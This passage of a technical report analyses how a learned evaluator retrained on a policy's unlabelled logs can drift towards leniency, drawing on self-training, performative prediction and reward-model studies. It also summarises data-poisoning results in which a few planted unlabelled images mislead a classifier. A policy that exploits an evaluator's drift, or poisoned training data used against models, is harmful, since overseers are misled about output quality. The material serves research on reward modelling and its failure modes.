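Kumar and colleagues rotated images of handwritten digits by angles that increased gradually from 0 to 60 degrees. A classifier trained on the nearly upright digits correctly classified 32 per cent of the most rotated ones. Self-training directly on the most rotated images raised this to 33 per cent, while gradual self-training raised it to 88 per cent. A classifier trained to predict gender from school portraits taken from 1905 to 1935 was 75 per cent accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Direct self-training raised this to 77 per cent and gradual self-training to 84 per cent.

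The order of the data mattered a great deal. When Kumar and colleagues pooled all the unlabelled digits for training, accuracy reached only 38 per cent. A company that mixes logs from all its checkpoints might lose most of the benefit in the same way.

Errors can still accumulate when every step is small. In one of their theoretical settings, Kumar and colleagues measure a step by the Wasserstein-infinity distance ρ, roughly the farthest any example must move to turn one distribution into the next. For linear classifiers with weights of length at most R, and with ρ < 1/R, a single step can multiply the loss by up to 2/(1 − ρR), apart from terms for the finite sample and the best achievable loss. With ρR = 0.2 the factor is 2.5, and their bound for a whole chain allows an initial loss of 1 per cent to reach 39 per cent after three steps, even with unlimited data. They also construct cases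 in which the loss does grow exponentially. However, the error stays at zero if the first classifier makes no errors, the classes remain separable and data are unlimited.

Policy training does not fit these assumptions well. The theory requires the share of each class to stay fixed, but policy training aims to increase the share of good answers. A KL divergence penalty also does not guarantee small steps in Wasserstein-infinity distance. Kumar and colleagues tested this difference by gradually increasing the number of fully rotated digits mixed with upright ones, with no intermediate angles. Successive datasets were similar in composition, but gradual self-training reached only 33.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as direct self-training.

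Training with a pass-or-fail reward resembles that second experiment. In the toy model, increasing R/β from 6 to 7 raises the share of accepted answers from 35 to 60 per cent. Some answers would have to move at least 2.7 logits to produce this change, because few lie between the rejected and accepted groups. With the logit reward, a half-logit step moves the whole distribution by half a logit. Checkpoints are therefore more likely to form a useful chain when the company rewards the logit.

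A label can also spread along a chain to examples it no longer fits. A 6 rotated gradually by 180 degrees becomes a 9, though each small step barely changes how it looks. Gradual self-training might keep labelling it a 6. The experiment stopped at 60 degrees, where this problem does not arise.

The same could happen with answers that grow longer during training. Suppose they start at 200 words and lengthen by 10 per cent at each checkpoint. Experts accepted the original answers but would reject anything over 600 words as padding. The answers pass 600 words at the twelfth checkpoint and reach about 1,350 at the twentieth. Each set closely resembles the one before, so the "accept" label spreads to every set, and nothing in the unlabelled answers shows that the experts' verdict changed at 600 words. This example violates the assumption of fixed class shares, because good answers disappear from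 the logs. For classes with bell-shaped distributions, Kumar and colleagues also require the centres to stay far enough apart, since otherwise a swap of the two classes could look like no change.

### How few unlabelled points can matter

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested whether a few deliberately placed unlabelled images could make a classifier assign one chosen image to a chosen wrong class. Across three datasets and three recent methods, this succeeded in 67 per cent of trials when the placed images made up 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data, and in 91 per cent when they made up 0.5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not fall, so a routine check would have missed the change.

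More accurate methods were more vulnerable to badly placed points. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and 0.2 per cent of the points badly placed, the three recent methods failed in more than 80 per cent of trials. Four older methods, which were only about 60 per cent accurate, rarely failed. When Carlini made the recent methods less accurate by using a smaller model and less training, they also became less vulnerable. He suggests that better methods are more vulnerable because they extract more meaning from unlabelled data.

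Extra expert labels helped some methods but not others. On CIFAR-10, MixMatch failed in five of eight trials with 40 labels and in one of eight with 4,000, while FixMatch failed in seven of eight with either number. With so few trials, even the MixMatch difference has a p-value of about 0.12 on a two-sided exact test.

One thousandth of a million logs is 1,000 answers, so even a small cluster could matter if it lies in the wrong place. But Carlini tested image classifiers and chose the points to cause an error. Training rewards a policy for high scores from the evaluator, not for arranging its outputs to change how a later evaluator judges one particular answer. His results show how sensitive semi-supervised learning can be, but they are weak evidence of how often optimized logs would cause such errors by accident.

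### Paraphrases and changes in quality

Reward models often lack the consistency that this method is meant to produce. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of alteration to a standard test in which a reward model must prefer the better of two answers. In the test's mathematics problems, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped these formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

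They then trained a reward model on paraphrases, minimizing

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α · (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²,

where x is the prompt, y an answer with a known score s, and ỹ a paraphrase of that answer. The first term fits the score and the second is the consistency term, with α = 10. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the standard and consistency-trained models ranked correctly, with the altered results averaged over the different alterations.

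| Type of question | Original text, standard | Original text, consistent | Altered text, standard | Altered text, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training improved accuracy on altered text by 3 to 4 points in three categories but reduced it in safety. It reduced accuracy on the original text in every category. Wu and colleagues regard the altered text as the better guide to quality because reward models may have overfitted to the original test. Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different alterations, such as added text that the reward model should ignore.

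The consistent model was also more useful for selecting answers. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, or chose answers for further training of the policy, a language model rated the consistent model's results as better in up to 59 per cent of comparisons. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so its ratings may have been biased towards answers that fit its own criteria for equivalence.

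These results support consistency training near labelled answers. Every paraphrase in the experiment was one step from an answer with a known score, so the supervised term anchored the consistency term. Most pairs in the company's logs would have no such anchor, and the consistency term would spread whatever score the evaluator already gave.

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of an answer and still change its quality. For example, shortening the variable names in a program leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes it harder to read. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that adding quotation marks around an answer may justify a lower score, so their test applies most alterations to both answers and checks only whether the ranking changes. Their training objective does not allow for such changes in quality, because it pushes the scores before and after the paraphrase to be equal. If experts judge answers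 partly on clarity, the evaluator learns to ignore some differences in clarity.

Conversely, "whale and seal" means something different from "dolphin and shark" but answers a request for two ocean animals equally well. Treating the two as equivalent would enlarge the neighbourhood without raising μ. But a much smaller edit, such as deleting "not" from medical advice, can turn a good answer into a dangerous one. An evaluator therefore has to define near neighbours by the experts' standards, for which textual similarity is only a rough substitute.

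Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train on both kinds of pair. A language model identifies attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to rank these pairs. Other pairs count as ties, with the loss

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest at Δ = 0.

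Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases for the ties but warn that rewriting an answer can change its quality. They prefer to place two existing answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant there, so the reward model should not prefer one for its length or style. The company could do the same with answers with and without a stock phrase, even if nobody had noticed the phrase.

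With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model, this training raised average accuracy on the standard test from 81.2 to 87.8 per cent. In another run, where an open model wrote the edits, accuracy on a reproduction of the altered test rose from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent. The ranked pairs train the evaluator to score close neighbours differently, which a consistency loss alone never does. But a language model chose the attributes and wrote the edits, so if it misjudged quality, the evaluator would learn the same error from the labels.

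## Repeated retraining and drift where expert labels are missing

A company that updates its evaluator once will probably do so again. It trains the policy against the new evaluator, the policy produces another million logs, and the evaluator trains on these logs and the same 500 expert labels. Every update changes the data for the next one, so small shifts in the threshold could add up over many rounds.

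### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The theory's main tool is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In the company's case, θ describes the evaluator, and D(θ) is the distribution of answers that the policy writes after training against that evaluator.

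The map requires that the same model always produce the same distribution. This holds if the company restarts from the same reference policy in every round. If it continues from the last round's policy, the logs also depend on earlier evaluators. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) classifies problems by how much information is available about the distribution map. The company has more information than a bank would, because it trains the policy itself and can estimate the resulting distribution with the tilting formula, but it still does not know how experts would judge the new answers.

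A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E_{D(θ_PS)}[ℓ(Z; θ)],

where Z is an example and ℓ is the loss. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model minimizes E_{D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)], where the data change along with the model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Under squared loss, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.33. The optimal model's predictions are slightly too extreme, but they make the coin more predictable, and its loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

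Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data distribution can move (in earth mover's distance) per unit of change in θ. β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change, and γ is the strong convexity constant, a lower bound on the curvature of the loss everywhere. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 0.2. If γ falls to 0.05, the bound rises to 2 and no longer guarantees convergence.

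Without curvature in the loss, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. In one of their counterexamples, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If θ is slightly above zero, y is slightly positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The next outcome is negative, so retraining moves θ to +1, and θ keeps alternating between −1 and +1 for every ε > 0.

Modern evaluators are neural networks, whose losses are generally not strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) relaxes the conditions on the loss considerably by assuming that the data change smoothly with the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This assumption seems reasonable for a policy that responds to scores, but it is harder to justify for one that responds only to a pass-or-fail verdict, because a tiny change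 in a score can reverse the verdict.

### Curvature comes from nearby labels

In Perdomo and colleagues' work, examples normally come with their true outcomes, so a stable model at least fits what happens. The company's logs have no expert labels, but the theorem can still cover its loop because the loss may include an entropy term for unlabelled examples. However, an evaluator that is stable in this sense fits only its 500 labels and its own confident predictions on the logs, so experts might still reject everything it accepts.

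The convergence condition also becomes harder to meet. In the toy model with slope 1, an expert label at distance d from the threshold contributes σ′(d) to the curvature of the loss. This is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.018 at a distance of 4, and 0.00005 at a distance of 10. A log with logit z contributes

−λ · σ′(z) · (1 − z·tanh(z/2)).

The contribution to curvature is negative when z is within 1.54 of zero. At λ = 0.5, it is −0.125 on the boundary (z = 0) and −0.053 at z = 1. Packed logs therefore reduce curvature near the boundary, where the evaluator needs it.

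Suppose the threshold is at 0 and all the logs lie one logit above it. If every label is at ±4, the curvature of the evaluator's loss at the threshold is 0.018 − 0.053 = −0.035, so the loss is not convex there. If half the labels are moved to ±0.5 and the logs stay the same, the curvature becomes positive, at 0.126 − 0.053 = 0.073.

The company could add curvature to the loss by penalizing movement of the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues suggest quadratic penalties for losses that lack strong convexity. In the toy model, a penalty of 0.1b² on the threshold b would hold it near −0.49 even if the nearest labels were at ±10. But using such a penalty means treating the old threshold as evidence, which preserves any error in that threshold.

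### The toy model as a loop

Suppose now that the policy responds to each small update to the threshold b by moving all its answers to x = b + 1, one logit past the boundary. Half of the labels are acceptances at L and half are rejections at −L. The loss and slope are the same as in the earlier example with a single update.

With a fixed set of logs, the entropy force eventually weakens as the threshold moves away. Here the logs follow the threshold, so each always exerts a force of 1 · σ′(1) = 0.197 towards leniency. The threshold stops only when the labels balance this force:

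σ(−L − b) − σ(b − L) = 2λ · 0.197.

For λ = 0.5 and a wide gap between the labels, the second term on the left is negligible. The threshold then falls until the evaluator gives the rejected examples an acceptance probability of about 0.2 (a logit of −1.4). It therefore stops about 1.4 above the rejected labels, at −2.60 for L = 4 and −8.59 for L = 10. If half the labels are at ±0.5 and half at ±4, the threshold stops at −0.80.

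| Weight of the logs, λ | Half the labels at ±0.5, half at ±4 | All labels at ±4 | All labels at ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −4.47 |
| 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.97 | −6.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.59 |
| 1 | −1.79 | −3.57 | −9.57 |

The drift grows with the width of the label-free region, and a smaller λ helps much less when that region is wide. Cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.01 almost eliminates the drift when some labels are close to the boundary, but only halves it when all labels are at ±10.

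Repeated retraining also has a larger effect when the gap is wide. If the logs stay at x = 1, where the first policy put them, training moves the threshold to −2.10 for L = 4 and −5.43 for L = 10. If the policy follows the threshold, the threshold moves a further 0.5 for L = 4 and 3.2 for L = 10.

Suppose the experts' true boundary is at 0. The policy's answers start at x = 1, where experts would accept them. They end at −1.6 for L = 4 and −7.6 for L = 10, where experts would reject all of them. The evaluator gives them an acceptance probability of 0.73 throughout, and it still classifies every expert-labelled example correctly.

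### What the result depends on

Fixing the evaluator's slope is one simplification. With slope w, the threshold stops about 1.4/w above the rejected labels, so it drifts further across an empty region when the slope is steeper. At w = 4 and L = 4, it stops at −3.65. But a steeper slope reduces the drift if some labels lie near the boundary. With half of the labels at ±0.5, the threshold stops at −0.42 instead of −0.80 and no longer crosses the rejections at −0.5.

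The model also assumes that the policy follows the threshold all the way down. A real policy would do this only while lower-scoring answers were easier to produce. Suppose instead that the policy is the ideal one for a pass-or-fail reward with R/β = 10, starting from the same reference answers as before. The threshold then stops at about −1.8 for L = 4 and −7.4 for L = 10, so the wide gap still produces much more drift. Both drifts are smaller than before because many answers already lie well past a lower threshold, and once the threshold is below −3, the centre of the reference answers, the policy gains little by making its answers worse.

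Using one dimension probably overstates how well the labels limit drift. On a line, a few labels on either side of the boundary limit its movement. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, the policy may change its answers in a direction along which the labelled answers barely vary. Labels that are close to the boundary in other directions would then do little to stop it from moving.

The size of each update also matters. If the company trains the evaluator to convergence before the policy responds, the loop does not settle at −2.60. With labels at ±4, the first update moves the threshold from 0 to −2.10, and the second moves it to −2.76. The logs are then at −1.76, fairly close to the rejected labels, and the third update moves the threshold past the logs to about 1.8, so the evaluator rejects the answers it had been accepting. After the policy adapts, the fourth update moves the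 threshold back to −1.4, which makes the evaluator lenient again.

The convergence condition explains this. At −2.60 the labels contribute a curvature of 0.080 and the logs subtract 0.053, leaving 0.027. Moving the logs by one unit changes the gradient by 0.053. The ratio of this change to the remaining curvature is 1.9, which corresponds to εβ/γ. Since it exceeds 1, each full retraining overshoots by more than the last. With half the labels at ±0.5, the ratio is 0.86, and full retraining gives −0.89, −0.70, −0.87 and so on, gradually settling at −0.80.

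The threshold of −2.60 is only locally stable, meaning that small updates do not move away from it. It is not performatively stable, because with the logs at −1.6, a threshold of about 1.9 has a much lower loss (0.13 compared with 0.40). For the mixture of perfect responders and non-adapting people described earlier, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold is even locally stable, and full retraining oscillates between two values, even though the classifier trains on true labels. Under their noisy response model, a locally stable threshold exists again.

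In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compare deploying a model after every small update with waiting for many updates. In their experiments, frequent deployment worked better when feedback was weak and worse when it was strong. They also prove that γ/β is a sharp threshold above which repeated gradient descent, which takes one step on each new distribution, fails to converge on some problems. With small steps, the toy loop still converges above this threshold because the feedback opposes each movement, but it converges to a bad evaluator.

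### Policies that keep raising their scores

If the company rewards the logit itself, the loop changes because the policy no longer depends on the threshold b. The tilted density is then proportional to π₀(x) · exp((x − b)/β), so changing b multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the density is normalized.

Perdomo and colleagues use a similar response in their credit-scoring simulation. Applicants have linear utility and a quadratic cost of changing their features, so their best response is x′ = x − εθ on the features they can change. The sign is negative because the score predicts default. Everyone shifts by the same amount, whether or not it takes them past a cutoff.

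If the policy pushes its answers far past the boundary, the entropy force nearly vanishes. With labels at ±4 and logs at x = 10, the threshold moves by only about 0.01. The evaluator gives the logs an acceptance probability of 0.99995, although no expert has judged an answer beyond 4. Because the threshold barely moves, any mistake about those answers persists through retraining.

The force from the logs has to be small compared with the force from the labels. If the labels were at ±10, they would be too far away to constrain the threshold much, and the same logs would eventually move it to −1.25. But the initial gradient is only 0.0002, so ordinary training might well stop before the threshold had moved noticeably.

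A changing slope w restores some feedback, because the tilt moves the average answer by w/β. At β = 0.2, raising w from 1 to 2 moves the average from 2 to 7, even if the threshold stays fixed. Since entropy minimization tends to raise w, the policy could move further from the labelled answers in every round.

### Retraining on self-assigned labels

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analyse a similar loop with pseudo-labels. People spend effort to change their features in response to a classifier, which then labels the new features. The classifier retrains on all earlier data plus N of these self-labelled examples and K new human-labelled examples, which are drawn from the population before it adapted. People who improve their features actually become more likely to be qualified.

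Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round, assuming that the classifier can fit its training data perfectly and that better features make qualification more likely. People change their features so that the classifier accepts them, and it then labels them all as qualified, including those who are not. The share of positive labels in the training data therefore grows, and the next classifier accepts more people. If K/N is below some threshold, the acceptance rate approaches 100 per cent.

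The true qualification rate can fall at the same time, because a more generous classifier gives people less reason to improve. Xie and Zhang prove that, under certain convexity conditions, qualifications decline after the first round of adaptation. In simulations with 100 human labels and 2,000 self-assigned labels per round, acceptance rose while qualification fell. They found similar dynamics on a credit-approval dataset that met none of their theoretical conditions.

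Xie and Zhang's model gives the classifier new human labels in every round, while the company's loop keeps the same 500 labels and adds a million new logs each time. On the other hand, Xie and Zhang's classifier labels every example, however uncertain it is. With a confidence cut-off of 0.8, answers one logit past the threshold would receive no pseudo-label, so they would cause no drift.

To stabilize the loop, Xie and Zhang draw each self-assigned label at random. An example with a score of 0.7 gets a positive label 70 per cent of the time. On average, these labels match the classifier's current predictions exactly, so they do not shift its predictions in either direction. They do make later changes harder, because moving away from the old predictions raises the loss. Random labelling prevents the classifier from reinforcing its own predictions, but it adds no information about who is qualified.

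### Labels only for accepted answers

The company might try to keep up by having experts review some of the answers it releases, but it would then have no expert verdicts on the answers the evaluator rejects. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show that training only on accepted cases can put the model as far from the correct solution as its parameters allow.

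Their example needs no feedback from the population. Every case is good, but 90 per cent have x = −1 and 10 per cent have x = 1. The model scores each case θx, with θ between 0 and a maximum B, and accepts cases that score at least zero. With all the labels, training chooses θ = 0, which accepts every case. Starting from any positive θ, the model accepts only the cases at x = 1. Retraining on these cases, which are all good, raises θ to B, and the model becomes as confident as possible in rejecting the other 90 per cent.

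Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious alternative that keeps the rejected cases and considers a range of possible labels for them. If the probability of a good label changes by at most Lₓ per unit of distance between cases, then a labelled case limits what the probability can be nearby, and the limits widen with distance. For example, with Lₓ = 0.1, if a labelled case has a probability of 0.5, the probability for a case five units away could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

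For a linear model with features of length at most R, one cautious update differs from an update with full labels by at most

(2LₓR/γ) · E[(1 − O) · d(X)],

where O is 1 for accepted cases and 0 for rejected ones, and d(X) is the distance to the nearest case accepted in any round so far. The bound grows with the distance from labelled data and shrinks with the curvature γ, the two quantities that control the drift in the toy model. The accepted cases alone cannot reveal Lₓ. In one of their experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by accepting a few applicants at random.

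### Guarantees at the end of the loop

If the company only wants a way to decide when the evaluator should withhold a verdict, conformal prediction is a standard method. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. For an evaluator, the set would be "accept", "reject" or both, and returning both means giving no verdict. The guarantee normally requires the calibration data to come from the same distribution as the new cases.

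Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when such a guarantee can hold for the data that a stable model produces. They measure feedback by a number L (unrelated to the label positions above), defined by

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, and d is a distance between the models f and g. If L ≥ 1, no procedure with a finite number of samples can guarantee both the chosen coverage and informative sets in every environment that satisfies the inequality.

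The proof compares two environments. In one, the probability of a positive outcome is always slightly higher than the model's prediction, and in the other it is slightly lower. Repeated retraining therefore leads to a stable prediction near 1 in the first environment and near 0 in the second. The two environments require opposite labels, but if the difference between probability and prediction is small enough relative to the number of samples, no test can reliably tell them apart, so a procedure that must be safe in both has to return both labels.

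If L < 1, a guarantee is possible, but the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², so it takes four times as many at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. In a semi-synthetic credit-scoring test, the coverage of sets calibrated on old data fell well below the 90 per cent target as feedback grew stronger. Retraining to near equilibrium and calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to the target.

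In a lending example, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that L rises when more applicants have scores near the cutoff. Packing should also raise L. In the toy model with a pass-or-fail reward and R/β = 10, raising the threshold by 0.01 logits changes the distribution of logs by about 3 per cent in total variation. This alone does not show that L exceeds 1 for the company, because L depends on how we measure the distance between evaluators.

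The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a company that knows more about how its policy responds may be able to rule out the difficult environments. But the positive results assume labelled samples from every new distribution, and unlabelled logs do not satisfy that assumption, however many there are. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the feedback when L is at least 1, since more data will not restore a general guarantee. The company might do this by limiting how far the policy can move in each round.

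### Predictions for an experiment

The distances calculated above are specific to the toy model, but the directions and rankings should also hold in a real loop if the explanation is right.

1. With entropy minimization and a pass-or-fail reward, small updates should make the evaluator more lenient, so that it accepts more of a fixed set of the reference policy's answers. With pseudo-labels and a high confidence cut-off, the threshold should hardly move.
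2. Removing the expert labels closest to the boundary should increase the drift, and removing a wider band should increase it further. The drift should slow down as the threshold approaches the nearest labelled rejections. If the width of the band makes no difference, the explanation is wrong.
3. Reducing λ should reduce the drift roughly in proportion when there are labels near the boundary, but much less than in proportion when the label-free region is wide.
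4. The error rate on old test labels should stay almost constant while experts reject more of the policy's current outputs. The average loss on the old labels should rise, as it does in the toy model with L = 4, from 0.018 to 0.11.
5. Freezing the policy after the first round should reduce the drift, with the largest reduction where the label-free region is widest. If a frozen policy leads to just as much drift, feedback is not the cause.
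6. Training the evaluator to convergence in each round should sometimes make it alternate between leniency and strictness, mainly when few labels lie near the boundary.
7. Rewarding the logit instead of the verdict should leave the threshold nearly fixed once the outputs have moved well past it. The evaluator's confidence in those outputs should keep rising, whether or not experts would accept them.

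## What experiments with learned evaluators show

Published experiments cover parts of this loop and differ mainly in how much the unlabelled data depend on the evaluator. In the least dependent case, the unlabelled answers existed before the evaluator. In control tasks, which fall in between, the agent produces the unlabelled behaviour as it trains. In the most dependent case, a language model trains on its own confidence, so the policy and evaluator are the same network. If feedback causes the drift, the drift should get worse as this dependence increases, unless trusted labels keep arriving.

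### Answers that existed before the evaluator

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the usual pseudo-labelling loop, with a confidence cut-off of 0.8, to an evaluator that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that each answer is the better one. In each round, the evaluator relabels all the unlabelled pairs and its training restarts from the same initial language model, so only the pseudo-labels carry over to the next round.

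The pairs came from eight public preference datasets with about 700,000 examples. The experimenters hid most of the labels, leaving a quarter for Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, and a sixteenth, or 43,750, for Llama3-8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether an evaluator prefers the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50.

| Training | Gemma-2B, average | Gemma-2B, difficult chat | Llama3-8B, average | Llama3-8B, difficult chat |
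|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 48.3 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Some of the labels | 52.4 | 36.0 | 68.8 | 40.8 |
| One round of pseudo-labels | 55.3 | 37.1 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| Two rounds | 62.2 | 37.1 | 82.8 | 64.0 |
| Three rounds | 62.5 | 35.7 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
| All the labels | 65.8 | 37.5 | 86.2 | 65.4 |

Three rounds of pseudo-labels closed 76 per cent of the gap to full labelling for Gemma-2B and 88 per cent for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B also did slightly better with a sixteenth of the labels plus pseudo-labels than with a quarter of the labels alone (83.7), so in this setting pseudo-labels replaced roughly 130,000 real ones.

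After its first training stage, Gemma-2B was underconfident. It gave most pairs a probability near 0.5 and was right more often than its probabilities implied. Three rounds later it was both more confident and better calibrated. As confidence rose, more pairs passed the cut-off, and the share of pseudo-labels in Llama3-8B's training set grew from 54 to 88 per cent. The toy model also predicts that a steeper slope will bring more examples over the cut-off, but an evaluator that starts out underconfident benefits from this.

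The exception was Gemma-2B's score on difficult chat questions, which stayed well below chance. He, Wang and colleagues attribute this to length, because the ordinary chat questions favour longer answers, the difficult ones favour shorter answers, and a small model cannot easily learn both. Training on all the labels left the score at 37.5, so pseudo-labels did not cause the problem. But they did not fix it either, and one would expect self-training to preserve a systematic preference for the wrong answer.

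A third model, PairRM, was already an evaluator and received no new true labels. Its average score rose from 58.0 to 70.1, mostly because its score on safety questions rose from 39.8 to 88.9. Its score on difficult chat fell from 53.3 to 43.0. Without a version of PairRM trained on the true labels, one cannot tell whether the pseudo-labels or the dataset itself caused the fall.

These gains are good evidence that the cluster assumption can hold for preference data. They provide little evidence about drift, because the pairs never changed. If the evaluator wrongly favoured some feature, no policy responded by producing more of it. The labelled and unlabelled pairs also came from the same datasets, so the labels covered the same region as the pseudo-labels.

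This type of evaluator also cannot become lenient in the sense used so far. It compares two answers in random order, so swapping them should reverse the verdict, which fixes the boundary at equal preference. Drift would have to appear as a growing weight on some feature, such as length, and an average over a fixed benchmark could easily miss that.

The evaluator trained with pseudo-labels also produced a better policy. The researchers used two versions of the Gemma-2B evaluator, one trained on labels alone and one that had also used pseudo-labels, to label data for one round of DPO on an untuned Gemma-2B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, the policy scored 1.41 before training, 1.76 with the first evaluator and 2.29 with the second. The researchers did not then train the evaluator on the new policy's answers, so the experiment did not complete a loop.

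### Behaviour produced by the agent in training

The best evidence against the predicted drift comes from experiments with simulated robots. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained an agent against a learned reward model and retrained the model on pseudo-labelled examples of the agent's own behaviour. This is the same loop as the company's, except that a teacher kept supplying labels.

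The teacher sees two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. The reward model assigns a reward to every time step and compares the two clips' totals with the Bradley–Terry model. SURF draws pairs of clips from a buffer of all the agent's past behaviour and pseudo-labels them with a confidence cut-off of 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. It also crops clips to slightly different lengths and keeps their labels, a form of consistency regularization.

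On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF with 400 teacher labels performed as well as an agent trained directly on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed about 2,500 labels to do so. SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks when both had the same number of labels, and it matched the agent trained on the true reward on four of them. Because the teacher was a program that applied the true reward, Park and colleagues could score the agents by the task's real success rate, which would have been low if the reward model had drifted badly.

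SURF most likely avoided drift because of its labelling schedule. With a budget of 400 labels, the teacher labelled ten pairs every 5,000 steps, over 40 sessions. SURF drew new unlabelled pairs at the same sessions, so new pseudo-labels arrived together with new true ones. Each session also covered behaviour the agent had learned since the last one, including any that exploited the reward model.

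The choice of pairs probably also helped. SURF uses three reward models, and the teacher labels the pairs on which they disagree most, which tend to lie near the boundary. In the toy model, labels near the boundary constrain it far more than distant ones do. However, PEBBLE used the same selection rule in these experiments, and no version of SURF had the teacher label randomly chosen pairs, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

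Another difference is that SURF samples unlabelled clips uniformly from a buffer of the agent's history, which begins with a phase in which the agent explores as widely as it can. A pair may therefore contain an early, clumsy attempt and a skilled one. An optimized language model's answers to a single prompt can be much more alike, in which case most pairs are near-ties.

The very high cut-offs should also limit drift. Cut-offs of 0.99 and 0.999 limit a pseudo-label's force on the boundary to 0.01 and 0.001, respectively. When Park and colleagues varied the cut-off on a walking task, only the lowest value, 0.95, clearly hurt performance. But even 0.999 is less strict than it looks, because a clip has about 50 steps, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and two clips can reach the cut-off with an average difference of 0.14 per step.

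Low weight on the unlabelled data does not explain the stability. SURF gave the pseudo-label loss the same weight as the loss on true labels, more than the λ = 0.5 of the toy model. Pairs below the cut-off, however, contributed nothing. Each training step used four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, and raising this to seven lowered performance slightly. Park and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the unlabelled data at the higher ratio.

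Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, studied video games in which almost every action earns no reward. Their estimator is trained on the few steps that earned a reward and, through consistency regularization, on the steps that earned zero. It assigns an estimated reward to a zero-reward step if its confidence passes a cut-off. The agent then learns partly from these estimated rewards and produces the next batch of steps.

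The method scored higher than a supervised alternative in five Atari games, with nearly double the score in Montezuma's Revenge. As in SURF, trusted feedback never stops, because the game keeps returning real rewards. But the estimator treats a zero reward as a missing label, so if it wrongly assigns value to a useless action, the game's zero does not directly correct the error.

The study is weaker evidence against drift than it appears from the scores, because the curves for three of the five games show the best score reached so far. This number can never go down, so an agent that improved and later collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good.

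To test the cluster assumption, Li and colleagues grouped the steps from one game and found fairly clear blocks of steps with the same reward, which they take as support for the assumption. But these rewards were the estimator's own estimates, so a spurious cluster would also pass the test if the estimator gave every step in it the same wrong label. The game could have supplied the true rewards for at least some of the steps, and a comparison with those would have been much more informative.

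### Models that train on their own confidence

The evaluator depends completely on the policy when a language model's reward is its own certainty. Training uses no expert labels, and every update to the policy also updates the evaluator. These systems show what happens to the relationship between confidence and correctness when training rewards confidence alone, but they cannot show a threshold moving because they have no accept-or-reject boundary.

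Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the entropy criterion as a reward. At each token t of an answer with T tokens, the model has a probability distribution p_t over possible next tokens. The reward is

R = −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t),

so the model earns more when it is more certain of each token. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 76.2 to 82.3 per cent on the mathematics test MATH500 and from 11.0 to 27.0 per cent on AIME, a harder competition.

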